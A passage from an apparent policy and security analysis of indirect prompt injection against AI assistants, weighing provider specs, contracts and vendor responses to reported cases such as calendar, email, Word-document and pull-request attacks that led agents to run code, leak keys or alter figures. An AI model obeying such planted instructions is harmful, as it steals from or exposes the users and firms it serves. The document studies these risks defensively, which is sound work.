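| Targeted mailbox | 5,000 | 100 | 100% | 63% |

The firm cannot tell from the average which row it belongs in, but an assistant that can pay invoices is an obvious target. Attackers can reach it easily because the firm has to give out an address to receive invoices. If one firm's assistant reads email and another's reads uploaded documents, attackers can choose whichever channel is less protected.

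Real browsing isn't random either. Khodayari and colleagues found lower rates on the most popular sites and higher rates in categories such as job listings and shopping. An attacker can also write a page to match the searches a particular kind of agent is likely to make.

The rate of attacks can change, and relying on a low rate may help to raise it. Google notes that attackers weigh the effort and expense of an attack against its benefits. In the past, these attacks were difficult, and a hijacked system often could not reliably carry out a harmful action. Google expects attacks to grow in scale and sophistication because AI systems have become more valuable targets and attackers are automating their work. If providers and integrators dropped their safeguards because attacks were rare, each attack would be more likely to benefit the attacker.

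The average would be useful to an insurer that covered all two million mailboxes, since the insurer cares about total losses. But if a contract assumes that third-party content is harmless, a single hostile email in a year makes that assumption false.

### Closed collections and known senders

The assumption is most defensible when outsiders cannot write anything the model reads. Suppose an assistant answers questions only from a product manual that the firm's own staff wrote and nobody else can edit. The manual contains no third-party content, so the firm can guarantee that it is harmless instead of assuming it, at least as far as the firm trusts its staff and controls their accounts.

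Many collections that a firm would call internal contain text from outsiders. An archive of old invoices is full of suppliers' text, a recruitment folder holds applicants' CVs, and a shared document may contain comments from people outside the firm. The firm has to ask who could have written or altered each item, which may have little to do with where the file is now.

An invoice assistant cannot work from a closed collection, because its job is to read what suppliers send. The firm could still restrict it to approved suppliers whose emails pass an authentication check, which verifies that a message comes from the domain it names. That would block the stranger in the original example, but not someone who has taken over a supplier's account. In May 2026 Check Point Research relayed an FBI warning about Kali365, a phishing kit that captures access tokens for Microsoft 365 accounts and gives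 the attacker lasting access to the victim's Outlook mailbox despite multi-factor authentication. Email sent from that mailbox would pass the firm's check. If each of 40 approved suppliers had an independent 1% chance of losing control of an account in a given year, the chance that at least one did would be about 33%.

In 2025, after an attack on the email summaries of Google's Gemini, researchers warned that a single compromised business account could spread planted text to many readers through newsletters and automated ticketing emails, TechSpot reported. The Shai-Hulud worm similarly compromised hundreds of widely used code packages in November 2025, according to Check Point. A coding agent restricted to an approved list of packages could have read altered versions under their usual names. Some coding agents also load a project's configuration files automatically and treat them as authoritative,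 so an attacker who alters one gains more influence than the author of an email would normally have.

An honest sender can pass on hostile text without noticing, for instance by forwarding a customer's message. Similarly, Microsoft says an assistant that has learned to trust a company's website may also trust the comments and forum posts on it, which nobody has vetted.

A list of approved senders is still worth having, because an attacker then has to take over an approved account or get the account's owner to pass on hostile text. The firm then assumes only that its suppliers will prevent both. Suppliers can do something about these risks, and the firm could add that duty to its existing sales agreements with them.

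## Which party's stated assumptions cover third-party content?

The firm could ask its suppliers to protect their accounts, but it can't get such an agreement from someone who steals one. Any promise about hostile text therefore has to come from the provider, the integrator or the user. Providers have published descriptions of how models should behave that treat third-party content as untrusted, but their customer agreements tend to leave the risk with the customer. No provider promises in these documents that its model will resist a planted instruction.

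### Information without authority

OpenAI's Model Spec ranks instructions by source. Root rules, which nobody can override, come first, followed by instructions from OpenAI, the developer and the user, and then by defaults that give way to context. Tool outputs, quoted text, file attachments and images rank below all of these and have no authority. OpenAI states that they are "assumed to contain untrusted data", so the model should treat any instruction inside them as information.

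The invoice model's contract made the opposite assumption, that content was clean. If a model always behaved as the Model Spec describes, the provider could drop that assumption from the contract, at least for planted instructions.

OpenAI does rely on integrators, however. It strongly advises them to put untrusted data in specially marked blocks or, where these are unavailable, in a structured format such as JSON. It warns that without the marking, the model can find it extremely difficult to tell a planted instruction from the developer's own. If the invoice application pasted a supplier's email into a developer message, the email would formally carry the developer's authority unless the model worked out that the text was a quotation. OpenAI asks the model only for a best effort at that. It also recommends that integrators tell the model enough about each tool to judge how far to trust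 it.

Anthropic reaches much the same rule by listing the parties a model works for, which Claude's constitution calls principals. These are Anthropic, operators (the integrators) and users. Documents, search results and tool results are "conversational inputs" from non-principals, and the model should treat instructions in them as information. If a user shares an email that contains instructions, Claude should not follow them directly, but should consider their presence when deciding what to do. When one instance of Claude hands work to another, it also treats whatever comes back as a conversational input, so a hijacked instance should not be able to give orders to the one that assigned the work.

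Anthropic also wants Claude to consider the interests of non-principals, for example by being honest with the other side in a negotiation. So third-party authors get some consideration under the constitution, although they have promised nothing in return.

Both companies' rules deal with instructions, but a thief may not need to give any. If the email is a convincing invoice with the thief's account number on it and no message for the assistant, the model treats the number as information, as both companies want, and pays. Not following strangers' instructions is therefore a weaker guarantee than *p*, under which the model proposes only authorised payments. To meet *p*, the model would also have to judge which information is true, or leave that judgement to something else.

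### When the user delegates

Neither company could tell its models to disregard every instruction in third-party content, because users often want the model to follow some of them. Someone who asks a coding assistant to add a feature expects it to follow the project's instruction files, whoever wrote them. According to its *Model Release Notes* (2026), OpenAI clarified in October 2025 that a model may treat relevant tool outputs as having implicit authority when this fits what the user intends and avoids unintended side effects.

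Under the OpenAI rules, the model should use its judgement here. It should ignore instructions that are clearly unrelated to the task and follow those that are clearly intended and low in risk. If an instruction might be intended but could have serious side effects, the model should ask. Otherwise it should make its best guess and tell the user plainly that it has done so. The model should trust an instruction file in the project's directory more than a stray text file in a downloads folder, and it should not trust a random web page at all.

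This wording dates from the October 2025 edition of the Model Spec, which OpenAI has since updated in December 2025 and August 2026. Its summaries of those updates list minor edits and changes concerning teenagers, false premises and the model's account of its own limits, but no change to the rules on untrusted content.

In one of OpenAI's examples of delegation, a user tells the model to follow the new security procedures on the company's internal wiki. An attacker has edited the page to include instructions to turn off two-factor authentication and give outside accounts administrative access. By giving the page authority, the user also gave it to anyone who could edit the page. OpenAI wants the model to point out these two instructions and ask the user to confirm them before changing anything.

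The model in the example has an easy clue, since few IT departments would tell staff to switch off two-factor authentication. If the attacker had changed only the address from which staff download a program, the page would have looked much as usual.

The firm delegates in a similar way when it asks the assistant to pay the week's bills, because the amounts and account numbers have to come from the emails. A change of account is relevant to the task and could be costly to get wrong, so under OpenAI's rules the model should ask before paying. The firm's owner may know no more than the model about who sent the email, but can at least call the supplier on a number already on file. If the owner approves the payment without checking, it becomes the owner's decision, and the provider has a much better argument that its model did its job.

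### A target is not a guarantee

In an assume-guarantee contract, a single run can show that a component has violated its guarantee. The Model Spec describes how OpenAI wants its models to behave, but OpenAI does not claim that they always behave that way. In March 2026, OpenAI said that it usually sets the Model Spec zero to three months ahead of its models' current behaviour, so some of the gap between the two is deliberate.

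OpenAI gives three reasons for the gap besides the limited coverage of training. Training may lag behind changes to the text, or accidentally teach behaviour that conflicts with it, which OpenAI treats as a serious bug. A model may also give the right answers in training for unintended reasons, then behave differently in a new situation. If Ye and colleagues are right that models resist injections by recognising familiar attacks, prompt injection is an example of this last problem. Later training can fix a lag, but it is hard to say what evidence would show that a model had learned the intended reason.

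Anthropic likewise warns that Claude's behaviour "might not always reflect the constitution's ideals". It promises to be open about the differences, for example in its system cards, the reports it publishes about its models. That commitment covers only disclosure. The firm might learn from a system card how often the model obeys planted instructions, but it would still have no promise about how the model will handle the firm's own inbox.

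The constitution's statements about responsibility look more useful to the firm. Anthropic describes itself there as "ultimately responsible for Claude" when explaining why Claude should trust it more than operators or users. This could refer to a duty to train the model well, and the passage does not commit Anthropic to paying for losses. Operators accept responsibility for appropriate use, and nobody at the firm or the software company chose to use the assistant to pay a thief. Anthropic could reply that connecting an open inbox to a payment function without further checks is itself an inappropriate use. The constitution does not settle which reading is right.

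Published targets can still help in a dispute. OpenAI publishes the Model Spec partly because a clear target helps people tell a bug from a feature. If the invoice model obeys a line hidden in an email, OpenAI can hardly claim it intended this. No component is at fault in such a case under the invoice assistant's contracts, but the model did fail to meet the Model Spec. What the firm can recover depends on its agreements.

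### What customers agree to

Under Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025), users use third-party content at their own risk, and Anthropic accepts no responsibility for resulting losses. Users are also responsible for all the inputs they submit and for all "Actions", meaning things the service does on their behalf, such as operating software. They acknowledge that Actions may not work as they intended, and that they should not rely on Actions without independently confirming their accuracy.

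How these clauses apply to a hijacked agent is less clear. The terms define actions as things done on the user's behalf and based on the user's inputs, and a user could argue that sending money to a thief is neither. But the agent was working on the user's task with the user's access, and the clause makes the user responsible for *all* actions. Another clause makes third-party content the responsibility of "the person or entity that provides it to our Services". That could be the thief, who has never accepted the terms, or the user, who connected the inbox but may not have opened the email.

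The financial terms are easier to read. Anthropic supplies the service "as is" and disclaims any warranty of reliability or security. It limits its total liability to $100 or whatever the user paid in the previous six months, whichever is greater. For a user who pays $20 a month, the limit is $120, however much the agent sent to the thief. Users also agree to indemnify Anthropic, which means covering its losses and legal costs, for claims arising from their use of the service. Anthropic notes that some jurisdictions do not allow all of these exclusions. (Whether a court would uphold them is a question for liability law.)

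The invoice assistant would come under different terms, because the software company uses the model through Anthropic's API and so accepts the commercial agreement. ConductAtlas, a site that tracks companies' terms, quotes an indemnity clause from a version of that agreement last updated in May 2026. Under that clause, the customer must cover judgments against Anthropic in third-party claims related to inputs or other data the customer provides, or to use that breaks the Usage Policy.

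If the firm sued Anthropic over the theft, the suit would presumably count as a third-party claim, because the firm is not a party to the commercial agreement. The hostile email also reached the model as input from the software company's application, so the software company could have to pay whatever the court awarded against Anthropic. Any "as is" clause in the software company's own contract with the firm would not help, because the software company would owe the money to Anthropic.

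According to ConductAtlas's summary, the commercial agreement also includes a mutual indemnity for intellectual property. A provider can therefore accept a defined risk by agreement, and it could in principle write a similar clause for attacks through third-party content. Anthropic's terms for schools instead exclude third-party features, services and other content from its services and disclaim responsibility for them.

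OpenAI and Google also limit what customers can expect. Loyal Agents, a project that classifies AI companies' agreements, quotes a clause from OpenAI's January 2026 business agreement that makes OpenAI and the customer independent contractors, not each other's legal agents. Legal agents owe duties, including loyalty, to the person they act for, so the clause makes it harder for a customer to argue that OpenAI owed such duties when an assistant paid the wrong account. Google's general terms, which cover the consumer versions of Gemini, supply the service "as is", and the project describes this as an implicit allocation of risk. Microsoft's 2025 account of its defences is a technical article, not an agreement, and like the Model Spec it accounts for hostile content without promising customers that an attack will fail.

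### Rules that miss the attacker

Anthropic's *Usage Policy* comes closest to regulating the third-party author. The current version took effect on 12 November 2026, according to ConductAtlas. It prohibits prompt injection aimed at bypassing the safeguards in Anthropic's products. It also prohibits using those products to seed AI systems' sources with content that misrepresents its origin, for example through a network of supposedly unrelated websites.

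The policy applies to "anyone who submits inputs" to Anthropic's products. Anthropic's listed examples are users of its apps, developers, cloud customers and the end users of other companies' applications, all of whom have some relationship to the product. The wording could be stretched to include a person who emails an assistant. A thief who used Claude to write the planted text would break the policy and might lose the account, but the policy has no penalty for one who wrote it by hand or with another company's model. Anthropic's *Using Agents According to Our Usage Policy* similarly concerns what people do with their own agents, such as monitoring someone without consent.

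The policy has one rule that would protect against hostile content, although it applies to machinery. When a customer uses Claude to control equipment capable of high-risk physical actions, the equipment itself or a controller independent of the model's output must enforce any safety limits, such as limits on speed or dose. These limits hold whether the model misreads an instruction or obeys one from a third party. In contract terms, Anthropic requires the customer to supply a component whose guarantee does not depend on the model.

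An equivalent rule for payments would require the invoice application to check every payee against a list the model could not alter. The policy's requirements for financial advice call for a qualified person to review advice about investments or an individual's taxes, but they do not cover paying a supplier's bill.

### Asking the user to approve

Product features often deal with the risk by having a person approve an action before the agent takes it. OpenAI's *Mga note ng pag-release* (2026), the Filipino edition of its release notes, describes ChatGPT Wallet, which OpenAI introduced in November 2026 to let an agent make purchases. Before the agent pays, the user reviews the merchant, items, total and card, then authorises the purchase with a face or fingerprint scan. The agent never sees the real card number.

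OpenAI does describe a result here. The agent does not pay through the Wallet until the user has authorised the purchase, and if the software works as described, this holds even when the agent has read a hostile page. How well this protects the user depends on what they can recognise on the screen. Most people would notice an unfamiliar merchant, but they would be less likely to notice that a planted review had led the agent to choose an overpriced hotel. An invoice assistant with a similar screen would need to show that the account number had changed, because the supplier's name and the amount could both look right.

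For connectors, which link a model to another service, the decision may fall to an administrator. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Enterprise at Edu* (2026), also a set of release notes in Filipino, covers a connector for the workplace messaging service Slack. Administrators can choose which actions ChatGPT may take there, such as joining a channel or uploading a file. Switching off uploads removes one way for a hijacked assistant to leak a document. But the administrator has to anticipate the danger, and may switch uploads on for a good reason without considering that outsiders can post in the same workspace.

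The Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic introduced in 2024, lets applications connect models to tools and data through programs called servers. Its 2025 specification requires the application to obtain the user's explicit consent before invoking any tool. It also states that developers should treat a tool's description of its own behaviour as untrusted unless it comes from a trusted server. The specification acknowledges that the protocol cannot enforce these principles itself, so whoever builds the application has to enforce them.

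Trusting a server is also different from trusting what it delivers. The firm's mail server may be reliable, but part of its job is to deliver email from strangers. The MCP specification does advise applications to validate tool results before passing them to the model. For an invoice, that could mean checking that the file is in the right format and the total is a number, but a fraudulent invoice would pass both checks.

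OpenAI points out in the Model Spec that users who have to confirm trivial actions repeatedly may get into the habit of confirming everything. An owner who has approved 40 genuine invoices this month is unlikely to study the next one closely. If the assistant asks only about new payees and changed accounts, the owner will see fewer questions and have more reason to take each one seriously.

### Where the assumption ends up

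The table sets out the main documents as if they were contracts. A promise in the fourth column may be one the customer makes to the provider, as most of the binding ones are.

| Party | Document | Assumption about third-party content | Promise | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Model Spec | Untrusted unless a higher instruction delegates authority to it | None; it sets a target for the model | Models do not fully match it |
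| Anthropic | Claude's constitution | Information from a non-principal | To the public: openness about where Claude falls short | Disclosure does not prevent or repay a loss |
| Anthropic | Consumer terms | May appear in inputs and outputs, at the user's risk | From the user: responsibility for all inputs and actions | The user may never see the text that the model reads |
| Anthropic, as quoted by ConductAtlas | Commercial terms | Can reach the model as part of the customer's inputs | From the integrator: cover for third-party claims over inputs | The integrator does not control what strangers write |
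| Anthropic | Usage Policy | Authors matter only if they use Anthropic's products | From customers: no prompt injection or deceptive seeding | Most attackers need no account |
| OpenAI | ChatGPT Wallet release note | None stated | To the user: no purchase without authorisation | A manipulated purchase can look normal |
| MCP's authors | MCP specification | Tool descriptions are untrusted unless the server is trusted | None; applications must obtain consent | A trusted server can deliver hostile text |

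OpenAI and Anthropic clearly expect their models to encounter hostile content, so neither could claim that it had not considered an attack through an email. But they state that assumption in documents where they promise customers no particular behaviour. In Anthropic's binding agreements, customers accept responsibility for what goes into the model and, under the consumer terms, for what it does. Only the Wallet comes with a stated result, which concerns the user's approval of a payment, regardless of what the agent has read beforehand.

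For the invoice assistant, this means leaving the contracts as they are and having someone accept the loss. The software company may have to cover claims against the provider, and the firm bears its own loss unless its agreement with the software company provides otherwise. Accepting those terms gives neither of them a way to keep hostile text away from the model, so they would have to build or buy that protection separately.

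## When an attack through content is reported, who accepts it as their flaw?

When a researcher reports a working attack, the company has to decide whether it exposes a flaw in its own product. A company that accepts the report usually fixes the flaw and may pay the researcher a reward called a bug bounty. It may also publish the flaw with a CVE number, which identifies it in a public catalogue that security teams and their scanning tools rely on. Companies often do only some of this, and they have responded very differently to attacks that look much alike.

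### Two refusals

Claude Desktop, Anthropic's app for personal computers, lets users add extensions that connect the model to other programs. In February 2026, *Claude Desktop Extensions Exposes Over 10,000 Users to Remote Code Execution Vulnerability*, by the browser security company LayerX, described an attack delivered through a Google Calendar event. LayerX gave Claude access to a calendar and to an extension that could run commands on the computer, then asked it to check the latest events and take care of them. Claude followed the instructions in one event and ran code from the internet. Extensions have the same access to the computer as the user, so an attacker could have read files and stolen stored passwords. LayerX rated the flaw 10 out of 10 on CVSS, the usual scale for severity.

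Infosecurity Magazine's *New Zero-Click Flaw in Claude Desktop Extensions, Anthropic Declines Fix* reports that Anthropic declined to fix the flaw and told LayerX that it "falls outside our current threat model", meaning the set of attacks a product's designers intend to defend against. Anthropic reasoned that users choose which extensions to install and what to let them do. A spokesperson added that the victim would have had to install these tools on purpose and allow them to run without asking for permission. Anthropic believes users should be as careful with them as with any other third-party software.

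That advice would help against a malicious extension, but both tools in LayerX's test worked as intended, and the hostile text came from a calendar. A user who installs a program has decided to trust its developer, not everyone who might send an invitation. Anthropic has a better point about the missing prompts, since a request for confirmation might have stopped the attack. LayerX also thought calendar data should never reach such a powerful tool unless the user had explicitly agreed at least once.

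In April 2026, OX Security reported on MCP, the standard for connecting models to tools. An application starts an MCP server on its own machine by running a command. OX found that the command runs even if no server starts, so anyone who can change the command can run code of their choice. Muncaster (2026), in *AI Autopsy*, lists four attack routes that OX found. In one, a planted instruction gets a coding assistant to alter its own MCP configuration. Anthropic answered that the behaviour was "expected" and changed its security policy to tell developers to take care with this kind of connection. Rankiteo's *Anthropic and Google* quotes Anthropic as calling the behaviour "an explicit part of how MCP stdio servers work".

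This refusal is easier to defend. Running a command is what this part of MCP is for, and Kevin Curran, a professor of cybersecurity at Ulster University, told Muncaster that the problem looked more like applications failing to check their input. In contract terms, MCP assumes that the user wants to run the command, and each application has to guarantee it. An application can guarantee this because it controls what goes into its configuration, whereas an invoice assistant can't control what strangers email it. Projects built on MCP have partly accepted the point and issued ten CVEs of their own. But Curran also noted that thousands of integrations now need a fix instead of one protocol, and he expects misconfigurations to persist for years. OX says the makers of the coding tool Windsurf never replied to its report.

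### Flaws that vendors fixed

Researchers at Aim Security found the attack now known as EchoLeak after about three months of reverse-engineering Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant for office work. The attack begins with an innocent-looking email that contains hidden instructions (Fortune, 2025). Copilot scans the user's email in the background, so the attack works without the recipient clicking on anything, and it could have sent internal data to the attacker. Microsoft fixed the flaw, which has the identifier CVE-2025-32711. It would have been hard to argue that the victims had consented, since they had only received an email.

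Microsoft has accepted other reports of this kind. It assigned CVE-2026-24299 to a set of Copilot flaws reported by the researcher Johann Rehberger and has since patched them, according to Embrace The Red's *Copirate 365 at DEF CON*. It also accepted as its own the flaw listed as CVE-2026-55145, which covers three ways an outsider's email could manipulate Copilot in Outlook, such as by getting it to put internal material into a reply to the attacker. Håkon Måløy, the Norwegian data scientist who found them, also reported that a web page could plant a lasting memory in Copilot. iTnews' *Microsoft can't kill dogged researcher's Copilot for Word worm* says that Microsoft fixed the memory flaw for every customer with no action needed on their part, but the Outlook fix works only if the customer has switched on a setting that flags external senders.

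Anthropic made a similar repair in July 2026 to web_fetch, the tool Claude uses to open web pages. A hostile page might tell Claude to visit a web address containing private information, which would deliver that information to the attacker. To prevent this, the tool was supposed to open only addresses that the user had typed or that a search had returned. But it also followed links on pages it had already opened, and Ayush Paul showed that a site could learn the user's name, home city and employer from the links Claude chose. Anthropic fixed this by stopping the tool from following links on those pages. Willison reports that Anthropic paid Paul no bounty, saying it had already found the problem itself.

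The tool, which is ordinary software, now blocks such links whatever the model has read, so Anthropic did not have to make Claude better at recognising hostile text. The change makes browsing somewhat less convenient.

Also in July, Anthropic patched a flaw in Claude Desktop that Oasis Security had found. According to Expert Insights' *Claude Desktop Flaw Let A Single Link Steal Data And Run Code* (2026), a single click on a crafted link could open the app and submit an attacker's prompt before the user could review it. The web version only filled in the text box and left the user to press send.

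### Bounties without CVEs

On GitHub, a Microsoft-owned site where programmers store and share code, outsiders can propose changes to a project ("pull requests") and comment on problems. Several companies offer agents that read these contributions and act on them. In April 2026 the researcher Aonan Guan, who had worked with colleagues at Johns Hopkins University, disclosed that planted text could make three such agents reveal a project's secret keys. The agents were Anthropic's Claude Code Security Review, Google's Gemini CLI Action and GitHub's own Copilot Agent. All three companies confirmed the findings. SecurityWeek's *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection* reports that Anthropic paid $100, Google $1,337 and GitHub $500.

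Anthropic rated the flaw critical, at 9.4 out of 10. It also told Guan that the tool "is not designed to be hardened against prompt injection", according to a copy of his post in ThreatCluster's *Comment And Control Prompt Injection Credential Theft* (2026). That is an odd position to take on a tool for finding security problems in other people's code, since it amounts to assuming that pull requests are clean. Anthropic blocked the one command that Guan had used and added security advice to its documentation. Guan told SecurityWeek that the attack would still work in principle because the agent kept more tools than a reviewer needs, although he had not tried to bypass the fix completely. Google added warnings to Gemini's instructions, and Gemini also kept its tools.

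GitHub closed the report as a known issue that it could not reproduce. Guan then showed from the agent's code that GitHub had built a filter to keep secret keys away from the commands the agent ran. GitHub reopened the report and paid him, though it called the problem a "previously identified architectural limitation". The filter seems to have mattered as evidence of what GitHub had meant to guarantee.

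The people who run a project also have some control. By default, GitHub withholds a project's keys from automated jobs when the pull request comes from an outsider's copy of the code. Guan says some projects override this, and other triggers, such as comments, have their own risks.

None of the three companies published an advisory or assigned a CVE, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties, then kept quiet*. Programmers often keep a tool at one version to avoid unexpected changes. Without a CVE, their security scanners can't flag the flaw, so they may never learn that their version is exposed. The Next Web attributes the silence partly to the lack of an established way to disclose flaws that arise from a model's behaviour and have only partial remedies. That can't be the whole explanation, because Microsoft had already issued a CVE for EchoLeak,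 a flaw in Copilot. Microsoft updates Copilot itself, so most of its customers have little to do when they hear of a flaw, whereas programmers with an old version of a GitHub agent have to act and received no warning.

Måløy's attack on Copilot for Word had a less settled outcome. When someone uses Copilot to draft a report from a Word document containing hidden instructions, Copilot changes the figures and copies the instructions into the new file. In his demonstration, it halved the financial figures. The new file can infect the next document in the same way, even if the original is gone, but each step requires someone to use Copilot on an infected file.

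Måløy reported the attack to Microsoft on 6 March 2026 and waited 144 days to publish, instead of the usual 90. Microsoft confirmed the attack and released a new version of the editing feature in April, which stopped his original wording but not a reworded version. On 14 July it upgraded the underlying model, and by the next day Måløy had the attack working again on an even newer model. He argues that a model has to read a text to judge whether it is hostile, and by then the text has already influenced the judgement.

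Microsoft accepted the report and worked on it for months. The Next Web's *A hidden line in a Word doc can rewrite your numbers* reports that Microsoft said it blocks malicious instructions at several points, and that customers should treat unknown content with caution and review what Copilot produces. If an attack still got through, the halved figures would look normal on the page, so a customer would have to check each one against its source.

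| Case | Route | Potential harm | Vendor's answer | CVE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Desktop Extensions | Calendar event | Control of the computer | Declined | None reported |
| MCP's local connections | Several, including planted instructions | Control of the computer | Expected behaviour; new advice to developers | Ten, from projects that use MCP |
| EchoLeak | Email | Theft of internal data | Fixed | CVE-2025-32711 |
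| Copilot in Outlook | Email | False summaries, leaked material | Fixed, if the customer enables a setting | CVE-2026-55145 |
| Claude's web_fetch | Web page | Leak of personal details | Fixed; no bounty | None reported |
| Three GitHub agents | Pull requests and comments | Theft of secret keys | Bounties and partial fixes | None |
| Copilot for Word | Shared document | Altered figures that spread | Two partial fixes | None reported |

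### Consent to a folder

Anthropic told LayerX that the user had given permission. The same argument is central to Adversa AI's *TrustFall*, published in May 2026, where both sides explain their reasons at length. The dispute concerns coding agents that programmers run on their own computers. When a programmer opens a downloaded project in Claude Code, a dialog asks whether they trust the folder. If they accept, settings inside the project can immediately start an MCP server, a program that runs with all the programmer's privileges. A stranger who wrote the project can use this to take over the machine. Like prompt injection, TrustFall depends on content from someone who has agreed to nothing, but it is not a prompt injection because the program starts before the model has done anything.

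Anthropic declined the report. It holds that the dialog is the security boundary for everything in the project and that a user who accepts has consented to the whole configuration, so it considers a program starting after acceptance to be intended behavior. In October 2025 it had fixed CVE-2025-59536, a flaw that did cross the boundary because it let a project start such programs before the dialog appeared.

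Adversa AI, a security company, objects that users don't know what they are accepting, though it does not dispute where Anthropic drew the boundary. Before version 2.1, Claude Code's dialog included a warning that the project's MCP settings could run code and an option to open the project with MCP switched off. The later dialog contains the question "Is this a project you created or one you trust?" and a statement that Claude will be able to read, edit and execute files "here", although an MCP server can read files anywhere on the machine. It lists no programs, and "Yes" is the default.

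Adversa AI found that Gemini CLI, Cursor CLI and Copilot CLI, like Claude Code, start a project's MCP servers once the user accepts the folder. Gemini CLI's dialog names each server, Cursor CLI's warns about MCP without listing the servers, and Copilot CLI's is as general as Claude Code's. All of the dialogs default to acceptance.

Adversa AI also complains that Claude Code's warnings are inconsistent. If a project's settings would switch off the permission prompts, the user sees a separate red warning with refusal as the default. A project that starts an outside program triggers no such warning, although the program can do at least as much damage and doesn't depend on the model to do it. Anthropic replied that the two settings concern different surfaces, and that extra protection on one doesn't mean a boundary is missing on the other. That reply is partly fair, since a company may add protection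 that it doesn't think it owes anyone. But the red warning shows that Anthropic sometimes doesn't treat accepting a folder as a strong enough sign of what the user wants.

Programmers routinely run strangers' code, for example when they install a package or build a project, and the word "execute" in the dialog gives them some notice. An experienced programmer who trusts a folder can't be wholly surprised when code from it runs. But people often open an unfamiliar project to find out whether to trust it. If they have to decide first, without being told what will start, they have little to base the decision on. Adversa AI seems right about the wording, and Anthropic could improve it without moving its boundary.

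The consent argument is much weaker on automated servers, where Claude Code can check pull requests with nobody present. No dialog appears, and Anthropic's official GitHub tool turns on a project's MCP servers automatically, so a stranger's pull request can start a program as soon as the job runs. The project's owner agreed to install the tool before that pull request existed. To treat this as consent, Anthropic would have to say that the owner agreed in advance to whatever strangers might send. That would make the owner responsible for the assumption that third-party content is clean, just as the firm would be if its permission to pay emailed bills without asking counted as consent to pay a thief.

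An employer can block a project's MCP servers on all its programmers' machines with one central setting that nobody else can override. Adversa AI's staff told Help Net Security that they rarely see anyone use it (*One keypress is all it takes to compromise four AI coding tools*). Because customers have to find the setting and switch it on, it will not protect most of the people who click through the dialog without thinking.

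### What 1,053 testers approved

Asking for permission is a better safeguard if people read what they approve. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reports an experiment on this. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to do coding work in an environment set up for the study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. At one point in each session, the vendor replaced the text of a permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The command never ran, even if the tester approved it.

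Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and fell to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic also gave the same commands to auto mode, in which a classifier (a program that sorts actions into safe and unsafe) replaces most of the prompts. Auto mode blocked 937 of the commands, or 89%, including 800 that testers had approved. Testers refused six that auto mode had allowed, and 110 got past both.

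Anthropic designed the comparison and had an interest in this result, because it was making auto mode the default and wanted to show that this was safer than asking people. It does not report how often testers or the classifier refused harmless commands in the experiment, and a reviewer who refused everything would have scored 100%. Anthropic relied on separate tests to assess auto mode against planted instructions.

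The sample is large enough that chance accounts for only about two percentage points either way. The artificial setting is a bigger problem. The testers had no code or passwords of their own at stake, and may have assumed that nothing in a study could do real harm. People working on their own machines might be more careful. The fall over the session is also hard to interpret, because testers who approve everything quickly may reach their fiftieth prompt sooner than careful ones, and Anthropic doesn't say whether it assigned the timing at random.

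Anthropic's records of ordinary use are consistent with the experiment. Users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts. Most of those commands are presumably safe, so the figure alone doesn't show carelessness, but 62% of users have at some point turned off all prompts or clicked "don't ask again" for a class of commands. Willison agreed that people tire of confirming things and that auto mode is better than asking them constantly, but he pointed out that auto mode missed 11% of the dangerous commands.

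None of this directly shows how people treat a dialog that appears once per project. Users reject 39% of the whole plans Claude presents for approval, compared with 3% of individual commands. They seem to pay more attention when a question is less frequent and concerns something they care about. Adversa AI says that programmers click through trust dialogs dozens of times a week, but it offers no measurements.

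Anthropic's position has become awkward, however, because it declined reports in February and May 2026 on the ground that users had given permission, then argued in August that users' approvals catch few dangerous commands. In its 2025 documentation for Claude Code, Anthropic advised users to review commands before approving them and to choose MCP servers from providers they trust, and said that it did not audit any servers. A company can hold people to a careless decision, much as a court may hold someone to a contract they never read. Such consent does little to prevent a loss, though it may affect who pays for it.

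The experiment also counts against one of Adversa AI's proposals, a separate dialog for each new server. More dialogs would give people more chances to click without reading, even if refusal were the default. Its other main proposal is for Claude Code to ignore these settings when they come from inside a project, so that a programmer has to enable them elsewhere. That would protect people who never read dialogs.

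### What the bounty rules cover

Bounty programmes state in advance which reports a company wants. Google launched a programme for AI flaws in October 2025, with rewards of up to $30,000. OODA Loop's *Google's AI bounty program pays bug hunters up to $30K* gives two of Google's examples: an indirect injection that makes Google Home unlock a door, and one that summarises someone's email and sends the summary to the attacker. Microsoft's test of security impact is similar. OpenAI's original 2023 bounty programme excluded the content of prompts and responses unless they had a directly verifiable security impact on one of its services. Under all of these rules, whether a report qualifies depends on the harm the attack does, and a calendar event that puts a stranger's code on the user's computer would appear to meet that standard. Anthropic's refusal in the LayerX case, however, depended on what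 the user had permitted.

Under Google's older *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules*, a security vulnerability requires a fix, but abuse risks are "often inherent to product features", so Google may decline to fix them and instead keep the feature and limit how far people can exploit it. Anthropic reasoned similarly in its answer about MCP's local connections. Indirect injection is hard to classify because it fits both descriptions. An assistant has to let emails influence what it does, but a thief who uses that influence to steal from one firm has still exploited a security hole.

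A company may also decline to pay because it already knows about a problem. Google (2023) excluded known issues from its first AI criteria, and Anthropic gave the same reason in the web_fetch case. This makes sense if a bounty is a payment for new information. But already knowing about a flaw is a poor reason to leave it open, and in its first reply to Guan, GitHub treated a "known issue" as if it were also minor. Bounties are also an unreliable guide to responsibility, since Anthropic paid $100 for a flaw it had rated critical.

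Many companies have no rules for deciding whether a reported attack is their flaw. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Li and Woods) examined the disclosure policies of 264 AI vendors and found that 36% had no channel for reports. An earlier version of the study, *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors* (2025), found that 18% explicitly mentioned AI risks. A researcher who found a way to steal money through the invoice assistant might get an answer from the model's provider but have no way to report the flaw to the software company that connected the model to a bank account.

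Roy Paz, who led LayerX's research, wants a "shared responsibility" model that makes clear who secures each layer of an AI tool. Security Boulevard's *We Need a Shared Responsibility Model for AI* (2026) also calls for one, after vendors called prompt injection, browser problems and user error "out of scope". The idea comes from cloud computing, where the provider typically secures its data centres and the customer secures its own accounts and data. That division works because each side controls what it is responsible for. LayerX's attack began in a calendar, passed through a model and ended in an extension, so assigning each layer to someone would settle who is responsible only if someone also had to control what passes between layers.

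### Accepted and declined

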